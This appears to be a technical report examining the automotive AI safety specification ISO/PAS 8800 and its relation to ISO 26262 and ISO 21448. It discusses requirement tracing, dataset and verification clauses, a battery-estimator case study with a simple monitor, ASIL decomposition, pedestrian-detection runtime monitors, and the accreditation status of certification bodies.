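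The resizing program is inside the AI system, but people wrote it line by line, so the ordinary rules for software still suit it. But if engineers trained the network on images resized one way and the program in the car resizes them another way, the network may miss pedestrians even though both parts pass their own tests. Developers therefore have to test the integrated AI system as well as its components.

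Hazard analysis stays at vehicle level, outside ISO/PAS 8800. However, the specification covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, because ISO 21448 deals with functions that depend on sensing the surroundings.

A developer may need ISO/PAS 8800 even when a hazard has a low rating under ISO 26262. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, give an example in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. A car mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway and offers the driver a hands-off steering feature meant only for motorways, which the driver accepts. The engineers rate this hazard S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, so a company that looked only at the ASIL would leave the software to its ordinary quality process. Under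 SOTIF, however, any hazard with severity and controllability above zero needs an assessment of the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues conclude that developers should then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the AI behind the hazard, whatever its ASIL.

### Conformity and the order of work

Clause 5, a single page, covers what a company must do to claim conformity. ISO also refers readers to it for how the specification tailors the two older standards. The detailed "shall" requirements in the later clauses bind a company only if it claims conformity or has promised it in a contract.

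Clause 7 covers safety management and sets out a reference life cycle. As Abbaspour and colleagues summarise it, developers begin the assurance argument and define the AI safety requirements, prepare data and build the model, verify and validate the AI system, and then monitor it in use. The life cycle resembles the V-model of ISO 26262, with a smaller V for the AI system inside the vehicle's V.

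The main difference is how often developers have to return to the higher-level design. A programmer who receives a clear requirement can usually tell whether it is feasible, but a team training a network may find out only after months of work. Skoglund and colleagues list several reasons why an AI system can fall short: the team cannot find suitable data, the network performs poorly in new conditions, or the evidence is too weak to support the claim. The vehicle team then has to change the design around the AI. For pedestrian detection, it could add a radar, lower the maximum speed at which the function operates, or restrict it to daylight.

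### From a brake command to an image

Clause 9 sets out how to turn a safety requirement on the vehicle into requirements on the AI. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for BSI, Hawkins (2025) lists the main rules and applies them to a stop-sign detector. The developer first defines the input space, which includes the roads, weather and objects the system will face and the format of its images. Each refined requirement must then trace back to a safety requirement, a critical scenario or a possible cause of an insufficiency, and the developer must justify the refined requirements as reasonable. If the AI system meets a requirement only in part of the input space, the developer must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle.

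*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a public example of a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, which a Swedish research project built in a simulator. The safety case is older than the specification but follows much the same steps.

| Level | Requirement or test |
|---|---|
| Vehicle function | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| AI component | Identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports less than 4 seconds to a collision |
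| Performance | Identify them with 93% accuracy within 80 metres |
| Dataset | Include images of crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| Check of the data | Plot the distances in the images and confirm that they cover this range |
| Test of the model | Count a detection as correct if its box and the labelled box overlap by at least 0.5 |

The overlap in the last row is the area the two boxes share, divided by the area they cover together. An assessor can follow this trace in both directions. For example, they can trace the team's decision to generate images at 100 metres back to the performance requirement, and from there to the braking function.

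The 93% figure is the weak point, because the team took it from an example in AMLAS (a method for arguing the safety of machine learning that Hawkins co-wrote) rather than calculating it from an acceptable number of injuries. They then checked in simulation that the system worked with that figure.

The risk that such a figure implies for a pedestrian depends on how the misses are distributed. A related requirement lets the detector miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the camera supplies ten images a second. The chance of missing somebody in five images in a row is about 1.7 in a million (0.07⁵) if the misses are random, but 7 in 100 if the detector always misses the same people. The team therefore added a requirement that in 99% of five-image sequences, the detector may miss no pedestrian in more than one image. That still allows failures in one sequence in 100, whereas the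 low-sun calculation in the section on SOTIF allowed one missed pedestrian in 100,000.

The SMIRK input space is also very narrow. It includes only clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who must be upright, so it excludes low sun and wheelchair users. These exclusions are not errors in the trace, since the data match the stated input space. For a real car, the developer would have to report these limits to the vehicle team, which would have to keep the function from operating in the excluded situations or handle them another way.

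*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 more broadly for assuming that someone has already used ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to break down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, this has not been done for cars that drive themselves in some conditions while the driver does something else. A team can therefore follow clause 9 carefully but start from an error rate that has no sound basis.

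The numbers that Abbaspour and colleagues propose for the motorway feature show how hard the breakdown is. The software must classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving. If it classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would allow 1,800 errors, so the limit of one error is 1,800 times as strict. Their example of a risk target is one undesired event per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres, so at most one in 1,000 of these errors may lead to an undesired event. They offer the figures only as a proof of concept, and they recommend measuring the resulting risk and tightening the requirements until it meets the target. This procedure is sensible, but it also requires separate evidence of what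 fraction of errors lead to harm.

### Requirements on the data

Clause 11 treats a dataset much as ISO 26262 treats software. The developer specifies, designs and builds it, then verifies, validates and maintains it. Every dataset requirement must trace to an AI safety requirement. The developer must also analyse how shortcomings in the data could violate the safety requirements, and specify countermeasures.

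*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) lists nine properties that developers can use to find such shortcomings: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Completeness fails if the car will drive at night but the dataset has no night images. Independence fails if consecutive frames of one video end up in both the training set and the test set, because the network is then tested on images almost identical to those it was trained on. It can also fail if both sets cover the same streets, as in nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of driving data. In research the paper describes, the scores of systems that draw road maps fell considerably when researchers separated the locations.

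Engineers can reuse methods from older safety work for the analysis. The guidewords the braking team used to find malfunctions also work on data. An analyst might use "no" to ask what happens if the data contains no pedestrians at night, and "wrong" to ask what happens if labellers mark shadows as people.

Abbaspour and colleagues include a dataset requirement that pedestrians in the images be at most 70% hidden. In their tests, an image at 70.0% passes and one at 70.1% fails. An image at the limit also fails if it was measured incorrectly. These tests show that the labels comply with the rule, but not that 70% is the right limit or that the detector finds a child who is 80% hidden behind a parked van. The dataset would contain no such child, so the model's test score would not cover that case.

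Hawkins's stop-sign example shows that a reasonable completeness requirement can call for more images than a collection has. It requires images of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. The listed values give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. The collection has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 per type. Some combinations cannot occur, but many of the others will have few real images or none. In the example, synthetic images make up for a shortage of heavy-rain images, and a random sample of those produced by generative AI is checked. An evaluator has to decide whether the artificial rain causes the model to make the same mistakes as real rain does.

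The images also come from Germany, although the car will drive in Britain and has a different camera. The example deals with this by removing signs that Britain does not use and arguing that the two cameras perform similarly. That may be enough for the shape of a sign, but it does little to show that the images represent British lighting, hedges or advertising boards.

Companies increasingly use AI to help with labelling as well. In their dataset paper, Abbaspour and colleagues report that one such tool can reduce manual work by up to about a third. Clause 15 of the specification covers confidence in tools and AI development software, but according to ISO the document has no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. If a labelling network overlooks the same wheelchair users as the pedestrian detector, they would be unlabelled both in the training images and in the reference data the team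 uses to check the detector.

### Verification and safety analysis

Clause 12 requires developers to test each AI component that can run alone, as well as the complete AI system. Every component test needs pass/fail criteria. To derive the tests, developers choose from methods that ISO 26262 already lists for software, such as testing at boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. They then validate the AI system inside the vehicle.

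The verification requirements that Hawkins lists do not include structural coverage, but one serves the same purpose by requiring developers to provide evidence for confidence in "the absence of unintended functionality and properties". For a team that has replaced code coverage with dataset coverage, this requirement is more useful than a percentage of executed code, though it is also harder to meet with images alone.

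The SMIRK team's tests show what a reasonably thorough attempt can achieve. Engineers who had not developed the model tested it on data the developers had never used. To test the whole braking system, the team identified 2,430 combinations of pedestrian position, appearance, speed and similar factors, and selected 25 scenarios that together contain every pair of values. This selection is efficient but leaves out about 99% of the combinations.

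The team also added a "safety cage", here a second trained model that rejects images unlike the training data. In the developers' own tests, it reduced false or badly placed detections from 711 to 20, while missed pedestrians rose from 191 to 212. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* treats missed pedestrians and unnecessary braking as separate hazards, and whether the trade-off is a good one depends on their relative danger. The answer varies with the vehicle and its traffic, so Clause 12 cannot specify it.

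Clause 13 applies when a test fails. Skoglund and colleagues describe the work as estimating the effect on safety, finding the root cause, and choosing a measure against it. Suppose the detector misses 30 of 200 wheelchair users at night. The cause may be that the training set has too few of them, that labellers drew boxes around the person but not the chair, or that nobody required the detector to recognise wheelchair users. Collecting more images would help with the first cause but wouldn't fix the inconsistent boxes. The specification includes a causal model for tracing errors to their causes, which gives an evaluator a reason to reject "we retrained the network and the test now passes" as a complete explanation.

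### Retraining and approval

Clause 14 has developers plan for operation, collect data from the road, evaluate the risks they find and periodically reassess the assurance argument. Its last steps are retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. Abbaspour and colleagues report that the specification requires any modified AI system to be approved again before it returns to operation.

This prevents a carmaker from obtaining approval for one set of weights and sending its customers another. It also makes frequent updates expensive. A carmaker that retrains its detector every three months has to approve it four times a year, each time with evidence about the new weights. Stored test images make part of this quick. But, as discussed in the section on SOTIF, a version that is on the road for only three months may never accumulate enough hours to support a claim about very rare events.

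### The assurance argument and the evaluator

Clause 8 requires developers to construct an assurance argument, the specification's term for a safety case about an AI system, from the evidence that the other clauses produce. It covers the context of the argument, the kinds of evidence, the roles of numerical targets and qualitative reasoning, and how to evaluate the result. Annex B gives an example structure. In the August 2024 draft, this annex included "assurance claim points", which mark an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence that needs its own supporting argument. For the pedestrian detector, a claim point could mark the assumption that the test images resemble the city's streets.

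In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO states that AI has so many uses and is changing so quickly that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on the process or the product that would achieve an acceptably low remaining risk. The specification therefore concentrates on principles for a "project-specific assurance argument".

This is an unusual statement for a safety specification. ISO 26262 assumes that a developer who follows the right process for an ASIL reduces the risk of systematic faults far enough. The committee has withdrawn that assumption for AI. Meeting every requirement in ISO/PAS 8800 therefore does not, on its own, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, which limits what a certificate against the specification can mean.

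As Hawkins lists the requirements, developers must define "sufficient measures", use an "appropriate combination" of test methods, and write test cases that "adequately verify" the safety requirements. This wording leaves the developer to judge what is sufficient, appropriate or adequate, and the evaluator must then agree or disagree.

As with UL 4600, the evaluator may find no missing activity, because a team can do everything that ISO/PAS 8800 lists and still set its thresholds too low. An evaluator who objects cannot cite a clause that requires a higher threshold, and a developer under pressure to launch will ask which requirement it has failed. The evaluator must know enough about machine learning to explain why the argument does not hold, and be independent enough to insist. The subclause on evaluating the argument is at most two pages long, in a 172-page document.

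Hawkins's example starts from a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, from which the developer derives a requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The model then has to reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false alarms and the placement of boxes. A detector that places its boxes perfectly and never raises a false alarm, but finds only 90% of the signs, would score 0.90 while missing twice as many signs as the 95% requirement allows. Hawkins recognises that the developer must justify the threshold, but the developer cannot do so from the score alone.

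The fog test has a similar gap. The stated aim is for the detector to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. The chosen model's reported score stays at 0.90 up to a haze setting of 0.5, but without a test of drivers in comparable fog, an evaluator cannot tell whether the detector has achieved the aim. The example only illustrates one pass through the life cycle, so these gaps are not a serious fault, but in a real project the evaluator would be responsible for finding them.

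Fixed thresholds would also have caused problems. A miss rate that is tolerable for a parking aid at walking pace could be lethal on a country road, and a figure set in 2024 might soon have been too lenient. The committee was probably right to leave them out, but it could have set more requirements for evaluators, such as reproducing a sample of the tests or examining some of the images themselves. The contents list shows no clause on evaluators' qualifications.

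### Annex C and its limits

Annex C examines which parts of ISO 26262 do not fit machine learning. The August 2024 draft of the annex had about one page on Part 4, which covers system development, and about six on Part 6, which covers software. This matches the finding by Salay and colleagues that most of the conflict is in software development. A separate annex covers identifying software units inside systems based on neural networks, one of the conflicts they described in 2017.

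Both annexes are informative, so a developer can depart from Annex C and still conform to ISO/PAS 8800, and an assessor cannot reject a project merely for that departure. Annex C also does not change the text of ISO 26262, so a team that claims to comply with ISO 26262 but does not meet one of its software requirements still needs a tailoring decision or an evaluated rationale under clause 4.2.

The annex can make that rationale easier to defend. The team no longer has to persuade a sceptical reviewer that ISO 26262 fits neural networks badly, because the responsible subcommittee has published an analysis of the gaps. The team still has to show that its substitute is good enough for the component. Iyenghar and colleagues' ratings of methods can help with this at ASIL A and B, but at ASIL D the reviewer has little to compare the substitute with.

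### How far existing standards can apply

ISO/PAS 8800 takes many of its concepts from ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 Technical Report on AI in safety functions across industries. The report classifies AI by what it is used for and by how far engineers can rely on existing standards.

The usage level describes the task. ISO/PAS 8800 is relevant where AI performs the function itself, as in pedestrian detection, or serves as a safety mechanism, such as a network that detects when dirt covers the camera.

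The technology class depends on the complexity of the problem and on whether existing standards are enough to show that the AI is safe enough. In class I they are (in a car, the existing standard is ISO 26262), while in class III nobody can yet identify sufficient methods. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 uses the same classes. A small decision tree that a reviewer can read might belong in class I. A pedestrian detector belongs in class II if one accepts that suitable data, tests and monitoring can make up for its unreadable weights, and otherwise in class III. A component could move to a lower class if somebody invents a better way to verify it.

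ISO chose not to use these classes explicitly in ISO/PAS 8800, so the developer does not have to declare that a detector is in class III. That declaration would be a valuable warning to an evaluator that no known set of methods is sufficient, however complete the assurance argument looks. The committee may have wanted to avoid disputes over classification, and the boundary between classes II and III is certainly debatable. But the same dispute then takes place inside the assurance argument, where outsiders cannot see it.

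A Technical Report contains no requirements. The draft of IEC 61508 relies on a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, for class II, and parts of that specification were still in draft in April 2026.

### The standards now in preparation

ISO must convert or withdraw ISO/PAS 8800 by December 2030, under the six-year limit for such specifications. The subcommittee plans to turn it into a series of International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain general requirements and the life cycle. Both became registered projects on 7 October 2026, at stage 20.00, the start of drafting. In March, ISO still listed Part 2 as a proposal.

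Part 2 will apply to any AI technology. Later parts can add requirements for particular methods such as machine learning, so more specific rules for a pedestrian detector would have to come in one of those. All these parts will be International Standards, so they will need wider agreement among national bodies than ISO/PAS 8800 did.

The working group on AI safety also began two Technical Reports on 2 June 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. DIN lists report 25016 as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, and it could give evaluators more worked examples to compare a project with. Report 25026, *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, could help them judge whether a score such as mean average precision suits the hazard. Neither can impose a threshold, because both are Technical Reports.

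The third edition of ISO 26262 may make some of today's tailoring unnecessary. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from the testing and certification company UL Solutions, predicted that the new edition would tailor Part 6 to machine learning, align with ISO/PAS 8800, and appear no earlier than 2027. ISO began work on the new Part 6 in October 2024 and has a working draft. Until the new Part 6 is finished, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024, remains current.

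Other parts are further along. Comments on a second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*, on vocabulary, had closed by March 2026, and the draft of Part 8 went to ballot in October. The second working draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, on production and operation, still excludes nominal performance, so a detector that misses pedestrians without any fault would still fall under the other standards. The draft also exempts systems already under development when the new edition appears, so a carmaker that starts work on a pedestrian detector today could finish it under the 2018 rules.

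## A worked case: a battery estimator divided between two standards

An electric car uses its battery's state of charge, or how full the battery is, to predict its range and to stop charging in time. No sensor measures the state of charge directly, so engineers traditionally estimate it by adding up the current that flows in and out, by looking up the charge level that matches the resting battery's voltage, or with electrochemical models. Skoglund and colleagues, at the Swedish research institute RISE, examined how an independent assessor could evaluate a neural network that makes the estimate instead. The estimator uses no camera or other complex sensor, so they needed only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

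The more dangerous error is an estimate that is too low. If the battery is 95% full and the network's estimate is 70%, the car keeps charging. An overcharged battery heats up, its electrolyte can decompose, and in extreme cases it goes into thermal runaway, in which heat drives reactions that release more heat. The most severe hazard in the study is gas from the battery entering the passenger compartment.

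### A simple part that watches a complex one

The design pairs the network with a monitor, a conventional program that reads the battery's voltage and temperature and blocks the network's estimate when they indicate danger. An engineer can write the monitor's limits in a sentence and test them at the boundaries, so the strict safety requirement goes to the monitor, which engineers can develop under ISO 26262. The network provides the better estimate in normal operation, and its developers follow ISO/PAS 8800. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, the same pattern is common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants because it limits how much of a system has to be highly trusted.

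In this pattern, the complex part keeps some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every one of the complex part's failure modes. For example, a monitor that checks only voltage and temperature limits would miss a charge estimate that is 20 points too high in the middle of the range, and the driver may then run out of charge on a fast road.

### Dividing the sensor faults

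To the rest of the car, the estimator is a sensor. The researchers therefore started from the ways in which sensors fail according to ISO 26262, and assigned each safety measure in its table to the monitor or the network. They left three concerns to the ISO/PAS 8800 process:

- **Behaviour in use:** can the system notice and manage abnormal estimates while the car is running?
- **Test patterns:** does the network give the expected output for prepared inputs?
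- **Invalid inputs:** does the system detect sensor values outside the valid range and respond properly?

| Failure mode | Example | Conventional measures | Concern for ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of range | The estimate is 130% | Plausibility check | Invalid inputs |
| Offset | The estimate is always 10 points low | Comparison of redundant inputs, correlation between sensors, plausibility check | Test patterns |
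| Stuck within the valid range | The estimate stays at 60% during charging | Comparison of redundant inputs | Behaviour in use, test patterns |
| Oscillation | The estimate jumps between 40% and 70% | Correlation between sensors | Behaviour in use |

All four failure modes appear on both sides of the division, so the network still needs safety work even with the monitor in place. The assessor also has to consider whether the training data are good enough and remain valid. A network trained on data from new cells may do badly once the cells have aged.

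### Injecting faults into the inputs

The experiment addresses part of the second concern. Skoglund and colleagues used the 25°C version of a published long short-term memory network, which carries information from one time step to the next. It produces each estimate from 300 steps of voltage, current and temperature. Its data came from one type of lithium-ion cell, including six mixed discharge cycles for training.

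The computer stores each input as 64 bits. The first bit is the sign, the next eleven set the scale (the exponent), and the rest hold the digits. The researchers forced a single bit to stay at 0 or at 1 from the start of a discharge cycle, then compared the network's estimates with those from the original data. They tested bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, for 372 combinations of input, bit and forced value. They left out the first two bits because a fault there could crash the program instead of changing the estimate.

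Faults in the voltage data caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature. This order would have been hard to predict from the inputs alone. Forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data most, yet the temperature faults changed the estimates least. The researchers attribute this to the network's internal weighting of its inputs, which nobody can interpret.

The effect also depended on how full the battery was. With a bit forced to 1, voltage errors were largest below about 44% charge, current errors above about 73%, and temperature errors below about 33%. The number format explains much of this. The program scales every input to between 0 and 1, and forcing a bit changes nothing if the bit already has that value.

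| Fault | An input of 0.8 becomes | An input of 0.4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Bit 12 forced to 1 | 1.6 | 0.4 (no change) |
| Bit 11 forced to 1 | 0.8 (no change) | 1.6 |
| Bit 10 forced to 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Bit 3 forced to 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |

For inputs of 0.25 or more, an exponent bit forced to 1 either has no effect or pushes the value above 1, where a simple range check would catch it. An exponent bit forced to 0 is worse because the false value stays within the valid range, so the system can detect it only by comparing the input with something else, such as a second voltage sensor.

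### What an assessor could accept

Skoglund and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should pass. They want the assessor to confirm that suitable safety measures exist and that test results show the measures work. They conclude that stuck bits can make the estimates markedly wrong, and that it is therefore critical for the monitor to detect such errors in the input data.

An assessor could reasonably accept the division of work and the finding that the network cannot be trusted alone when its inputs are faulty, but would find it much harder to accept that the whole design prevents overcharging. The researchers left testing the monitor to future work, along with further failure modes from all three concerns. They plotted the network's errors but set no limit on tolerable error.

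Their two error measures, absolute deviation and root mean squared error, also discard the sign of the error. A 15-point underestimate, which could lead to overcharging, scores the same as a 15-point overestimate. The data cover only discharging, whereas overcharging happens while the battery is plugged in. The researchers believe the results are illustrative for charging too, and point out that a low estimate at the end of a drive can carry over into the next charge. That is plausible, but an assessor should ask for charging data.

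### Splitting one requirement between two elements

ASIL decomposition is ISO 26262's formal procedure for splitting a safety requirement between two parts. The first edition of the rules, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011), allows developers to split an ASIL D requirement into C and A, B and B, or D and QM, where QM means ordinary quality management. If QM counts as 0 and A to D count as 1 to 4, the two new ratings add up to the original. Developers write the original rating in brackets, as in B(D), and the requirements for random hardware failures stay at the original level.

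Each element must satisfy the original requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. Suppose preventing overcharging is an ASIL D requirement. Under a B(D) and B(D) split, the network would have to be able to prevent overcharging by itself, and its developers would need to show ASIL B rigour. The methods of Iyenghar and colleagues go up to level B, so they could help the developers show this.

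The D(D) and QM(D) split suits the battery better, because the monitor is simple enough to develop at ASIL D. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends this split. The monitor takes the original rating, and developers can treat the learned component as unrelated to safety once they have analysed how the two could fail together and removed the causes. This applies only to the requirement they have split, so the learned component may still be responsible for other safety requirements.

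The split is not valid if a single cause can make both elements fail. If one copy of a pedestrian detector misses a wheelchair user, an identical copy will too. Under Part 9, duplicating devices or software is generally not enough to lower an ASIL. If the elements are not sufficiently independent, both inherit the full rating, as *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) also explains. The network would then have to meet ASIL D.

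The battery design could have this weakness, since the network and the monitor both use voltage. If a fault makes the voltage read too low before the signal reaches them, the network may underestimate the charge while the monitor detects no excess voltage. That leaves only the temperature limit, which reacts once the battery is already hot. If the fault affects only the network's copy of the signal, the monitor still works. The experiment corrupted the network's inputs and did not include the monitor, so it cannot distinguish these cases. A separate voltage sensor for the monitor would help, provided it does not share a power supply or a design flaw with the first.

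Even a few shared causes can make two elements much more likely to fail together. If each fails once in 1,000 uses and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause, both fail together about once in 10,000 uses, a hundred times as often as if they were independent. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018), the current edition, adds guidance on such dependent failures and an annex on how to identify them. For automated driving, Betschinske and colleagues would give credit for redundancy only where the channels share no failure modes, and they count identical functional deficiencies as shared failure modes.

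*Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes building this kind of redundancy into a single large network. Separate branches process the camera and laser sensor data and feed a shared internal representation, so that one branch can continue if the other fails. The paper leaves verifying the branches' independence to future work. The implementation it describes converts the laser data into an image, which one network then processes together with the camera image. An assessor would have good reason to treat that network as a shared cause of failure.

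### When the monitor has to see

The battery monitor can be simple because voltage and temperature directly indicate danger. Pedestrian detection has no comparable signal. If the detector misses a person, it requests no braking, so a monitor has no output to block. To catch the miss, the monitor would itself have to detect the person.

Unnecessary braking is somewhat easier to contain, because a monitor can limit how hard or how long the car brakes without sensing the road. But the same limit also weakens the braking when a pedestrian is in the way. To tell the two situations apart, the monitor again needs its own perception.

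Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tried to avoid this by checking whether a detector's outputs are consistent over time. Their framework, FAME, turns a rule written in formal logic into a small monitoring program. In the test, the rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead to be detected with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran a standard detector through 200 simulated driving scenarios, half ordinary and half with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians.

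The detector failed in 31 of the 100 difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures (93.5%). In one of the failures, the car turned into low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking nearby had vanished. The monitor gave no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios and used less than 0.1% of the detector's processing time.

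These are promising results for such a lightweight program, but the sample is small. With 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to about 79%. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of ordinary scenarios. If each scenario lasted a minute, that would be about two false alarms an hour. They also counted a failure whenever the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so a high score is less surprising than it looks.

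In the two missed cases, the detector mistook the pedestrian for something else, such as a statue. The rule did not apply because it covers only objects already classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang suggest a further rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. A simulator has a record of which objects are real pedestrians, but a monitor on the road would have to identify them itself.

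They also argue that an ASIL B monitor could support an ASIL D function. Under Part 9, that works only if the detector achieves at least ASIL B and meets the requirement on its own. If the detector is rated QM, the monitor needs ASIL D. Part 9 also recommends giving the safety mechanism the higher of the two ratings.

Other monitors use the detector's internal values. In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) trained a small network to recognise from these values when a laser-based detector has missed a road user ahead. They tested it on 6,019 frames of real driving, 918 of which contained a miss.

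| Share of misses caught | Share of good frames with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | At least 92% |

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), a paper on camera-based aircraft landing, calls a monitor's false rejection of safe situations its availability cost. TRIM's availability cost is prohibitive. At the setting that catches 95% of misses, about four in five alarms are false, and at two frames a second the car would get more than one false alarm every second. Yatbaz and colleagues themselves describe TRIM as a supplementary signal, not a standalone safety mechanism.

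A more capable monitor does better. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, compare a detector's internal values with those of a general-purpose vision network and reject images where the two disagree. With the false-alarm rate set to 5%, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. In rain, snow and fog, the figure rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. The vision network has 86 million parameters and adds considerable computing time. Nobody can interpret its weights either, so the monitor needs the ISO/PAS 8800 process as much as the detector does, and no simple part remains that could be assigned the ASIL D requirement.

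The car also needs a safe response to an alarm. When a battery monitor detects danger during charging, the car can stop charging. ISO 26262 tacitly assumes that a function is safe once it is switched off, according to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), but an automated vehicle has to keep operating. If a monitor rejects the detector's output at motorway speed, another system has to perceive the road well enough to bring the car to a safe stop.

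## What certificates attest and who stands behind them

The assessor who judges a pedestrian detector may work for the company that developed it, because ISO 26262 and UL 4600 require independence from the development team but not from the employer. A company that wants to convince its customers can also hire a certification body, which issues a written statement that a product or process meets stated requirements. At least four companies have announced such certificates for ISO/PAS 8800 since April 2025. Three of the certificates cover how a company organises its work, the fourth covers a circuit design that protects network traffic, and none of the four covers a trained model.

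### From the developer to the accreditation body

The developer builds the product and writes the safety case. An assessor from the certification body examines the evidence, and a colleague who took no part in the assessment decides whether to issue the certificate. An accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany, ANAB in the United States or UKAS in Britain, checks the certification body.

Accreditation is a check on the certifier, not the car. IAS (2025), another American accreditation body, says that before accrediting a certifier of management systems, it reviews the certifier's own management, assesses its procedures on site, and watches its auditors at work on a client's premises. IAS adds that accreditation does not endorse the products a certifier approves and covers only certification within the listed scope.

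A certifier also needs a scheme, which determines what it examines, against which requirements, and with which techniques, according to DAkkS's *Certification bodies for products, processes and services*. In functional safety, certifiers often write the scheme themselves. DAkkS's *Anlage zur Teil-Akkreditierungsurkunde D-ZE-11190-01-03* (2023), the accreditation scope for the certifier TÜV SÜD Rail, names the company's own scheme and lists the parts of ISO 26262 it applies. In its *Certification Scheme List*, the American certifier exida calls its scheme proprietary and supplies the document on request. Two certificates that name the same standard can therefore rest on different amounts of checking.

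Three international standards govern the bodies in this chain. The one for certifiers of products is ISO/IEC 17065, or ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2012).

| Standard | Applies to | Main rules on impartiality |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | The certifier may not design or make what it certifies, or act as a consultant to its clients. |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | The certifier may not sell management-system consultancy to anyone, but it may give generic training. |
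| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, which examine an item and report on it | A Type A body must be independent of everyone who designs, makes, supplies or uses the items. Types B and C may belong to such a company. |

All three standards require a body to look for threats to its impartiality and deal with them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 acknowledges that the client's fee is a potential threat, but none of the three prohibits charging one.

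### Is ISO/PAS 8800 in anyone's accredited scope?

At least one accreditation covers ISO/PAS 8800, and it belongs to the chipmaker NVIDIA. NVIDIA sells the computers on which many carmakers run their driving software, and it also operates a laboratory that inspects systems other companies build with its technology. ANAB's *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) for NVIDIA included ISO/PAS 8800 in January 2025, a month after ISO published it, and ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* (2025) still listed it in June.

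The accreditation covers inspection under ISO/IEC 17020, not certification, though ANAB (2026) describes the laboratory's work as a foundation for future certification. The inspection method in the scope is documentation review, so an inspector could find that a detector conforms without running it on any images.

Certification bodies seem to be slower. exida lists accreditation for ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 but not for ISO/PAS 8800. In April, OmnexFuturepast (2026) announced accreditation for the same two standards and for the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434, but did not mention AI. DAkkS's *Anlage zur Teil-Akkreditierungsurkunde D-IS-11190-01-02* (2024) includes the 2019 version of ISO 21448, which was a publicly available specification like ISO/PAS 8800, so the latter's provisional status can hardly be the obstacle. UKAS has accredited BSI to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001,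 a general standard on managing AI, so AI is not an obstacle in itself either.

The accreditation status of SGS-TÜV Saar, which issued two of the four certificates, is harder to establish. The company is a joint venture between the testing group SGS and the German association TÜV Saarland. In its 2026 brochure, *Functional Safety and Cybersecurity*, the company says DAkkS has accredited it for functional safety, cybersecurity and SOTIF. The brochure also advertises AI services but does not list AI among the accredited areas. SGS makes a broader claim in *SOTIF Assessments, Audits & Certification*, where it describes itself as accredited for "all standards relevant to functional safety in automated driving" and offers certification for ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600.

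DAkkS keeps the current accreditation scopes in a public database, and only an entry there would settle the matter. Such entries are specific. For example, DAkkS's *Anlage zur Teil-Akkreditierungsurkunde D-IS-12088-02-04* (2024), which covers SGS-TÜV Saar's cybersecurity inspections, lists each standard by number and nearly always by year. The annex dates from May 2024, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed.

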